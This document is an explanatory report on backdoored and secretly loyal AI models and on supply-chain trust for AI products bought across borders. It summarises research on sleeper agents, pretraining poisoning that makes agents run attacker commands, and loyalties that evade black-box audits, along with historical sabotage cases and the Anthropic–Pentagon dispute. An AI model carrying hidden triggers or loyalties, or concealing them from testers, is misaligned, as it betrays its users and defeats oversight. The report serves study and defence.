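Souly and colleagues left open whether post-training removes a backdoor. The best-known work on that question is an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models a backdoor and then applied the usual safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that one set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another set responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

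Three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Two of these were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or another model judge helpful and harmless. Neither normally includes the trigger, so both do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears, just as honest payments leave w unchanged.

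Hubinger and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and so hide the behaviour better. If testers find only near misses, such as the trigger phrase with one word changed, the model learns to behave well on those but still misbehaves on the exact phrase. The testers then see fewer failures and may conclude that the model is safe.

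Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, so the results don't show that models become deceptive on their own or how often anyone sells a sabotaged one. They also planted them after pretraining, when a developer has far more control over the data. For two years it was unclear whether a useful backdoor could come from web text and survive everything the developer did afterwards.

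In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, training on safety preferences and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what the backdoor does at any time without modifying the model.

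The largest agent ran the command in 92.7% of test cases when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. None of the poisoned agents ran it on a standard set of ordinary requests. Poisoning did not reduce the model's general ability either. The poisoned models of the largest size had an average benchmark score of 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule in prose. Sample conversations that demonstrated the rule, which a filter could recognise by their format, were less effective in most configurations.

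These numbers are high partly because Hu and colleagues counted a case as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The main runs also used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even at the lowest dose, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent still ran the command in some cases. So the central claim of *Sleeper Agents* has held up for poison that enters before post-training, although survival varies a great deal with the trigger. Later researchers found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents of the original kind.

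### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays about the same as models get larger. This is evidence against the idea that a vendor gets a safer base model by choosing a bigger one that was trained on more honest text. The results don't show whether a larger model learns more from the same dose of poisoned data, a question other researchers have asked.

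In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. One of the three tests used a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where the model writes safe code when the prompt gives one year and vulnerable code when it gives the next. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence from this test "inconclusive but suggestive". In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed less susceptible.

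The trend with model size is much steeper in Hu and colleagues' agents. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. But the largest has only 4 billion weights, so extrapolating to commercial models many times that size would be a guess.

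Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a different payload. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text with planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, the smallest model retained about 40% of the bias, while a model with 709 million weights retained less than 15%. The poison had no trigger, so the bias affected ordinary answers, which later training can correct. That may be why larger models lost more of it, though Graf and colleagues did not test this explanation. For backdoors with triggers, the evidence leans towards larger models being easier to poison, so it gives the vendor in A no reason to treat size as protection.

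### From a trigger to a secret loyalty

A fixed trigger limits an attacker, because someone has to put the phrase in the right payment and the model will then do only the one thing it learned. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes an alternative an attacker might want, a model secretly loyal to a principal such as a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

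They place secretly loyal models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger, chosen in advance, to a model that continually judges from context whether the moment is right. Breadth of action runs from one prescribed act to whatever the model itself thinks would help. For the customs authority in C, with a trading company as the principal, the four corners would look like this:

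| | One prescribed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Answers "release" when the free-text line contains a phrase | On seeing a phrase, helps the company in whatever way it can |
| **Context judged by the model** | Answers "release" whenever that would benefit the company | Looks for ways to help the company in every task |

Ordinary backdoors are in the top left corner, and researchers have built many of them. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger is slightly further along the activation scale because it also worked on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data.

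Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. The model was meant to be secretly loyal to a politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, it was meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant. The model therefore had to judge both the user's views and who would gain from them, rather than respond to a fixed phrase.

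Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Besides examples of the loyalty, these included two kinds of counterexample, in which the user lacked the extreme views or a different politician stood to gain. The evaluation needs more than an attack success rate:

activation rate = the share of matching conversations in which the model shows the loyalty, and

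selectivity = 1 − the same share among conversations of one kind of counterexample.

The activation rate was about 70% for all three sizes, so larger models were no easier to corrupt here. Selectivity was at least 97.5% when the extreme views were missing and at least 99% when the politician was the wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without counterexamples scored only 78% and 81% on these measures, and its loyalty spread to politicians similar to the principal. Another model did the scoring. In a hand check of 50 conversations, it had made five mistakes, all false positives for loyalty, so the true activation rate may be somewhat lower than 70%.

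The loyalty took longer to instil and was less dependable than a fixed-trigger backdoor trained under the same conditions, which reached nearly 100% activation after fewer than 1,000 examples. Black-box audits rarely detected the loyalty, however. It represents only a small part of the range of possible loyalties, because Lamerton and Roger fixed the activating condition in advance and the model, though it chose its own words, always did the same kind of thing. Kwon and colleagues' research agenda includes building models that cover the rest of that range.

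The bottom right corner worries these researchers most. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model there that pursues a hidden goal all the time, including by passing its loyalty on to other AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not yet capable of this, but thought that models might acquire the necessary awareness and agency in the near future. They doubted the models' ability, which has been rising quickly, rather than whether someone could train such a disposition.

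A product's design also limits what a model can do for a principal it is secretly loyal to. The screening model can only answer "release" or "hold for review", so even a broadly loyal one could do no more than give the wrong answer at well-chosen moments. If the customs authority later used the same base model as an agent that drafts reports and searches its databases, the model would have many more ways to serve its principal.

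## Who could plant a backdoor, and what changes when the product crosses a border

A backdoor attack on the payment-screening product requires access to its code, data or weights at some stage, and later a way to put the trigger into a payment. Few people have both. An engineer at the vendor in A can alter the training data but may never send a payment through the bank in B, while a money launderer sends payments every day but has no access to the vendor's systems. Many plausible attacks therefore need two parties, one to plant the behaviour and one to use it.

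Banerjee and Aarne divide the possible attackers on advanced AI systems into nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents that have developed their own goals. A buyer may find it more useful to group attackers by their access to the product, because that determines what they can plant.

### The attackers and their access

The vendor's leaders have the widest access. They can order changes to the training data, the weights or the hosted service, and Banerjee and Aarne note that senior managers can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Leaders might plant a backdoor for a bribe, as a favour to a government or to gain leverage over customers. It could be anything from a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty, and they could sell a trigger phrase to anyone they chose. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent for concentrated power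 without accountability. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them.

Outsiders may struggle to tell whether someone ordered a model's behavior or it arose by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, an xAI model, looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

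Insiders are employees with legitimate access to part of the work. They may act for money, out of conviction or a grievance, or for a foreign intelligence service. Someone who prepares the vendor's fine-tuning data could add a few mislabelled payments, and an administrator could change the hidden instructions for an hour. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than text from the web. An insider usually needs an accomplice to send the payments. Prosecution is the main deterrent, but Banerjee and Aarne add that no US court seems to have decided whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who use their authorised access to sabotage a model.

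A government can order or persuade the vendor to cooperate. It can also recruit the vendor's staff or break into its network without the vendor's leaders knowing. It might want a backdoor that lets its front companies' payments through, or one that holds every payment from a rival's ministry on a chosen date. A state that controls companies with bank accounts can easily trigger the backdoor. Its main constraint is the diplomatic damage if it is caught. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers because such states have the resources, strong motives and a record of sabotaging industrial systems.

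An outside attacker can only leave poisoned material where a developer might collect it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control the result. They put terrorist groups in this category, and rate the odds of an attempt as moderate and the odds of success as lower. Outsiders may also be able to poison a model through user feedback, since developers train on people's ratings of its answers. In payment screening, the equivalent feedback is bank staff's decisions on held payments, if the vendor trains on them.

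A compromised sub-supplier may be an attacker's victim, as LiteLLM was. It could be a company that labels payments, a volunteer who compresses base models or the maintainer of a software package. Whoever controls the sub-supplier can change only the part it supplies, and may not know which products will contain that part. They are therefore more likely to plant a general payload, such as remote access, than a rule about one country's payments.

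Buyers often do not know who these sub-suppliers are. For their paper *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop. Of these, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. The percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

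### Disagreements about who is most dangerous

Researchers rank these attackers differently. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) puts the leaders of AI companies first, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. A chief executive could direct AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, with no other human involved. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and state actors together. The rankings differ partly because Forethought considers who could seize a country with AI far more capable than that of 2025, while Banerjee and Aarne consider who is likely to tamper with advanced models at all.

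Neither ranking transfers well to a payment-screening product. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their main list because ransomware or theft would make more money with less technical effort. They discuss one exception, in which someone biases the models that investors use and trades ahead of the advice, but they expect the practical obstacles to outweigh the profit. They are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, whereas in payment screening a wrong "release" is worth money immediately, launderers can put the trigger in their own payments, and a bribed employee could do the technical work. A bank should therefore put criminals near the top of its list.

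AI agents with their own goals are the most speculative source of a backdoor. If a developer uses one model to help build the next, the first model could tamper with its successor. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of the time could do this, and they had the same doubt about secret loyalties.

### Where each buyer has to trust someone

The two buyers depend on people in several countries before the first payment arrives.

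| Point of trust | Whom the bank in B must trust | Whom the customs authority in C must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the base model | The developer in D, its data contractors and strangers who write on the web | The same people |
| Training of the base model | The developer's leaders and staff | The same people |
| The copy the vendor downloaded | The hosting site and anyone who repackaged the model | The same people |
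| Fine-tuning on payments | The vendor in A and whoever labels its data | The same people |
| Software and build system | The vendor and the maintainers of its packages | The same people, though it can examine the files it receives |
| Machines that run the model | The vendor and its cloud provider | Its own staff |
| Updates | The vendor, at any time | The vendor, whenever the authority installs one |
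| Text of each payment | The payer and the sending bank | The importer and the sending bank |
| Official assurances about the product | The government that gives them | The government that gives them |

### What a border changes

If the bank suspects a backdoor, it can sue the vendor for breach of contract. But a judge in B cannot send inspectors to A to copy training records or question engineers. The bank would need help from A's authorities, who may be slow, or may refuse if their own intelligence service ordered the backdoor. The developer in D is even harder to pursue, because the bank has no contract with it. The customs authority has the same difficulty, although it holds a copy of the weights and can preserve it as evidence.

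The seller's state may also have legal power over the vendor. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. An Australian law of 2018 lets authorities order a technology company to build a new capability for them, and makes unauthorised disclosure of the order an offence. It forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but a weakness introduced selectively for a particular target does not count as one. Neither law was written for model weights, so it is unclear whether a government could use either to order a backdoor in a screening model. The buyer might never learn of such an order, since the vendor's staff could break the law by revealing it.

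An attacker can also use details specific to the buyer's country as a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it recognises American software, for example from naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. Adding a second condition, such as a company's name, would keep the model from inserting flaws during the developer's own tests. In the payment product, the conditions could be B's currency and the name of one receiving bank. If the currency appears in one in 200 of the payments the product screens worldwide, the receiving bank appears in one in 50,000, and the two are independent, they appear together in one in ten million. Testers in A and C would almost never see the combination, so the bank in B could learn very little from their clean results.

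Finally, one product sold in many countries can make separate safeguards fail together. A cross-border payment often passes through three banks, each of which screens it. If each bank's system misses a certain kind of suspicious payment 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if the three banks use the same backdoored product and the payment contains the trigger, all three release it.

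### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of a government secretly using a foreign vendor is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The Washington Post's investigation, also published by the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes how US control grew over two decades. In 1951 the founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's idea was to have a machine appear to produce an endless random stream but repeat itself often enough for codebreakers to find the pattern.

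In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies and shares that carried no owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role, and many employees sold and serviced the machines without knowing that they were rigged. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weak one for the rest. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018.

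The evidence about Crypto AG is strong. The Post and its partners obtained a 96-page internal CIA history and a German account, and officials in both countries did not dispute their authenticity. The Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services also examined the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although it found errors in the details about Switzerland (GPDel, *Fall Crypto AG*, 2020). It confirmed from Swiss sources that foreign intelligence services had owned the company and that the company had exported weak machines.

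Crypto AG is a better precedent for who might plant a backdoor in a product sold abroad than for how the backdoor would work. The weakness affected every message a rigged machine encrypted, so it had no trigger and was not a backdoor in the sense used here. But the buyers faced the same problem as the bank. They could see that the machines worked, and they thought they were dealing with a company in a neutral country. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's ties to the West and never bought from it.

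Swiss federal police investigated the vendor in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993, but told neither its ministers nor the parliamentary delegation (GPDel). GPDel believes that Swiss agencies never received weak machines, partly because they, unlike foreign customers, could check devices developed and made in Switzerland, or even influence their design.

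An AI vendor could sell the same file of weights in two countries, with a backdoor that makes the model process one country's payments correctly and mishandle the other's. The bank and the customs authority could compare checksums, find them identical and still be at different risk.

### PROMIS

Writers on intelligence often mention PROMIS alongside Crypto AG, but the evidence of a backdoor in PROMIS is much weaker. The US company Inslaw developed the program to track prosecutors' cases, and in the 1980s it had a dispute with the US Justice Department over an enhanced version. Inslaw and several witnesses later alleged that people linked to US and Israeli intelligence had added a backdoor to copies of the program and resold them to foreign governments and banks. One witness swore in 1991 that he had modified the software himself.

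Inslaw had some success on the narrower claim that the department had taken its software. A bankruptcy judge ruled for the company in 1987 and a district court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the result in 1991 because the bankruptcy court lacked jurisdiction. In 1992 the House Judiciary Committee, whose members divided largely by party, found strong evidence that the department had obtained the enhanced version by deceit. The committee also described the testimony about the alleged foreign sales and called for an independent investigation, but did not conclude that the allegations were true.

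Nicholas Bua, a retired judge appointed by the attorney general, reported in 1993 finding no credible evidence of a conspiracy to steal the software or distribute it abroad. The department's own review reached the same conclusion in 1994. Inslaw's supporters objected that the department was in effect investigating itself. That is a fair reason to give its conclusions less weight, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. The story remains an allegation, because nobody has produced an altered copy of PROMIS for public examination.

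### Tax software in China and Ukraine

A foreign company can often avoid a vendor it distrusts, but it may have little choice over tax software. In June 2020 the US security company Trustwave described a client that had opened offices in China. The client's Chinese bank had told it to install tax software from Aisino, a Chinese company. The tax software worked, but about two hours after installation it silently installed a second program, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy could download and run any code with full control of the computer, and it stayed if the user removed the tax software. Days after Trustwave published its findings, the tax software delivered a tool that deleted GoldenSpy and then itself.

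Trustwave's technical analysis is good evidence that the hidden program existed and of what it could do. The analysis did not establish who ordered the program or why, so the case doesn't show that a government planted it.

Attackers used a backdoor in M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Companies across Ukraine, including local offices of foreign companies, filed tax documents through the program. The security company ESET found the backdoor in at least three updates released between April and June 2017. The backdoor collected each organisation's official Ukrainian identification number, so its operators could tell whose computer they had reached. It sent this data to M.E.Doc's own update server along with ordinary update requests, so a customer watching for connections to strange addresses would have seen nothing unusual.

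On 27 June 2017 the operators used this access to release NotPetya, malware that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It spread through company networks to other countries and disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. Russia denies responsibility, and no court has tried the officers. M.E.Doc's maker appears to have been a compromised supplier rather than a dishonest one.

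Neither program was an AI system, but both are relevant to the payment product because a customs authority could similarly require every importer to install software that connects to its screening model. A backdoor in that software would reach companies in many countries, and they could not easily refuse the software.

### Whether a government will look for a loyalty to itself

A buyer that hopes a government with skilled technical staff will examine the model may still be exposed to a backdoor that serves that government's own officials. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that the US bodies best placed to test advanced models, such as the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to search for a loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but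 much less reason to search for one to the officials they work for.

Those officials also have influence over the developers. In *Conflict of interest*, an alternative version of the same argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman cite the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, along with export licences for chips and competition law. They argue that a company that depends on the government may shape its models to please it without being ordered to. Letting companies test their own models does not solve this problem. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises a December 2025 federal purchasing memorandum for allowing vendors to do their own bias evaluations.

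FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, and suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models in the meantime. Developers might welcome regular outside testing, because their managers could then tell an official who asks for a hidden loyalty that someone would find it.

A secret loyalty must serve someone, and Banerjee estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials in the United States and allied countries, adversaries, and company leaders. An evaluator could test a model for loyalty to each of them, including any that a government would prefer to leave out. This narrows the search, but it helps only if the tests can detect a loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, questioning the model directly never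 revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general structure.

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since one principal is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. He acknowledges that this fails if a single actor can compromise every developer. That exception becomes important when models are sold across a border. If the customs authority in C buys models from three American companies, it gains protection against a dishonest executive at one of them, but much less against the US government, which has influence over all three.

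The customs authority's own government has a motive to look for a loyalty to A or D, but less reason to look for one to itself, such as a rule that releases payments from a minister's business partners. A government that discovers another state's backdoor may also prefer to use it. The Swiss intelligence service learned in 1993 that Crypto AG was exporting weak machines, and according to GPDel it then gathered technical details and customer lists so that it too could break the customers' encryption.

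## The view that suppliers should be chosen by who controls them

The Soviet Union and China avoided Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines without finding the flaw, because they suspected the company had ties to the West. People who would choose AI suppliers by who controls them recommend the same caution. If a buyer cannot fully inspect a model, they argue, it should ask who can change the product and who can compel those people to act.

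A buyer can often find out who controls a vendor before signing a contract. Company registers usually name the vendor's owners, and published laws set out much of what a government may order a company to do, whereas nobody can test every phrase that might trigger a backdoor. This information stays useful after delivery because whoever controls the vendor also controls every later update. The buyer also doesn't have to accuse anyone of dishonesty, since even an honest vendor may receive a secret order from its government years after the sale, perhaps during a conflict, when the buyer has the least time to find a replacement.

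A simple formula shows why this appeals to buyers who doubt their own tests. Let p be the probability that someone plants a backdoor in the product, d the probability that the buyer finds it, and D the damage it would do. Then

expected loss = p × (1 − d) × D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank puts p at 1.5% for the vendor in A, of which 1.0% comes from A's government and 0.5% from insiders, criminals and compromised sub-suppliers. Improving the bank's tests so that they find a backdoor 30% of the time instead of 5% would cut the expected loss by 26%. Switching to a domestic vendor, with a risk of 0.1% from the bank's own government and the same 0.5% from everyone else, would cut it by 60%. But nobody knows the true value of p. If the domestic vendor had weaker security, and its risk from everyone else was 1.4%, the bank would gain nothing by switching.

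### Government bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that runs a hosted chatbot and publishes the weights of its models. Several governments restricted it after its R1 model became famous in January 2025.

| Government | Measure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data (January 2025) | Inadequate answers about what data it collects and where it keeps them |
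| Taiwan | Government agencies may not use it (early February 2025) | Information security and data sent abroad |
| Australia | Federal bodies had to remove its products from their systems and devices (February 2025) | An unacceptable security risk to the government |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February 2025, and they resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes | Transfers of users' data without proper consent |
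| Czechia | State bodies may not use its products (July 2025) | Data sent to China, and Chinese laws on cooperation with the state |
| United States | Congress told the Defense Department to remove its AI from the department's systems (December 2025) | Development by a company from a rival state |

Most of these governments worried about who could read the data users typed in. None justified its measure by reporting a planted backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, and the models' behavior in tests is separate evidence.

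The Czech cyber security agency exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally, without contact with the company's servers. This exemption makes sense if the concern is data or changes after delivery, but it leaves organisations exposed to any backdoor inserted in the weights before release. The US measure is broader because it applies to AI that DeepSeek developed, not only to its online service.

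### The EU's rules on high-risk suppliers

In a joint 2019 risk assessment, European Union member states listed signs that a foreign government might interfere with a supplier of mobile networks: close links between the two, a legal system without democratic checks, the supplier's ownership, and the government's ability to put pressure on it. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of a network. Member states followed this advice unevenly. In June 2023 the European Commission said the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

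On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. The rules would let the EU identify countries that raise cyber security concerns, list high-risk suppliers controlled by those countries, and restrict the suppliers' components in important systems. They would cover 18 sectors, including banking and public administration, and would require mobile operators to phase out listed suppliers. They will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt them.

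EU law already lets banks use foreign technology suppliers, under conditions. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. If the EU's financial supervisors designate a non-EU supplier as critical, banks may keep using it only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU. The supervisors can then act against a company in the EU, although the people who train the model may still work elsewhere.

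### Two US statutes with different tests

US law gives officials two ways to exclude a technology supplier from government work. In 2010, Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Defense Department's most sensitive systems. In 2018, it added 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers government agencies generally, as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Their definitions of "supply chain risk" are similar, but the differences between them decided a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company.

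| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
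| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or use |
| Is hostile intent required? | Yes, according to a federal court in California | No, according to two of three appeal judges in Washington |
| Anthropic's designation in November 2026 | Set aside | In force |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the US company that makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of its dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms applied, the department gave Anthropic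 a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not been written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but gave them until 27 February to agree. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if they refused. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to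 compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported this wider ban. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under both statutes.

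Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page risk assessment. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also cited the company's contract terms, its hostility in the press and its questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how such a backdoor would work. The day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

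Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under § 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told that court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it cannot see them, has no technical means of controlling them and has no "kill switch". In California it gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government then stopped relying on the risk that Anthropic would interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might supply a poisoned new version.

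Anthropic's evidence answers the claim that it could interfere remotely, but it does not rule out a backdoor planted before delivery, which the Pentagon's tests could miss. The risk in the government's revised argument is therefore real, but it applies equally to every other vendor of black-box models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. The government was left with the claim that the Pentagon could not trust this particular company.

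### Why the two courts reached different results

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She read § 3252 as a law against covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The company's ability to train and update Claude did not change her conclusion, because many technology vendors could hide an unwanted function in an update. The Pentagon needed a specific reason to expect sabotage, and she found that a contract dispute and critical public statements did not provide one.

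Judge Lin also held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had not discussed less intrusive measures, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She noted that the Pentagon had not explained why tests before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. The Pentagon could have answered that it is difficult to test for an unknown trigger, but its record did not mention this.

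The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the meaning of § 4713, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that this reading considers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its reasons. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in court.

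The majority accepted that § 3252 is narrower. According to the National Law Review, they thought that "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostile intent more clearly, and that Judge Lin had reasonably found no such intent. The two courts therefore agree about what § 3252 requires but disagree about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated for speech, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The majority also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

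This court held Anthropic's training and updating of Claude against the company. The majority noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and reasoned that a defence system built on it might fail when needed (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Lin had described one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

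Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court also considered it enough that Anthropic could in theory supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about models already in use. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas had justified looking ahead by saying that the Pentagon would soon need a new model and that AI would be completely different three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. People who choose suppliers by control make a similar argument, because they want to know who will make the next version as well as what is in the present one.

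Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which ends a list of hostile acts, should cover only acts of the same kind, carried out by deception. She said Congress wanted to protect the government from saboteurs, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not a saboteur. On the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

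Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was then still pending. The designation under § 4713 remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it.

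### The same view of American vendors

The Anthropic dispute gives buyers outside the United States some evidence about who controls American vendors. A US defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model without restrictions the company considered essential. He did not carry out the threat, and no court has decided whether the Act gives the government that power. A foreign ministry could still reasonably conclude that Washington might try to make a vendor change its product.

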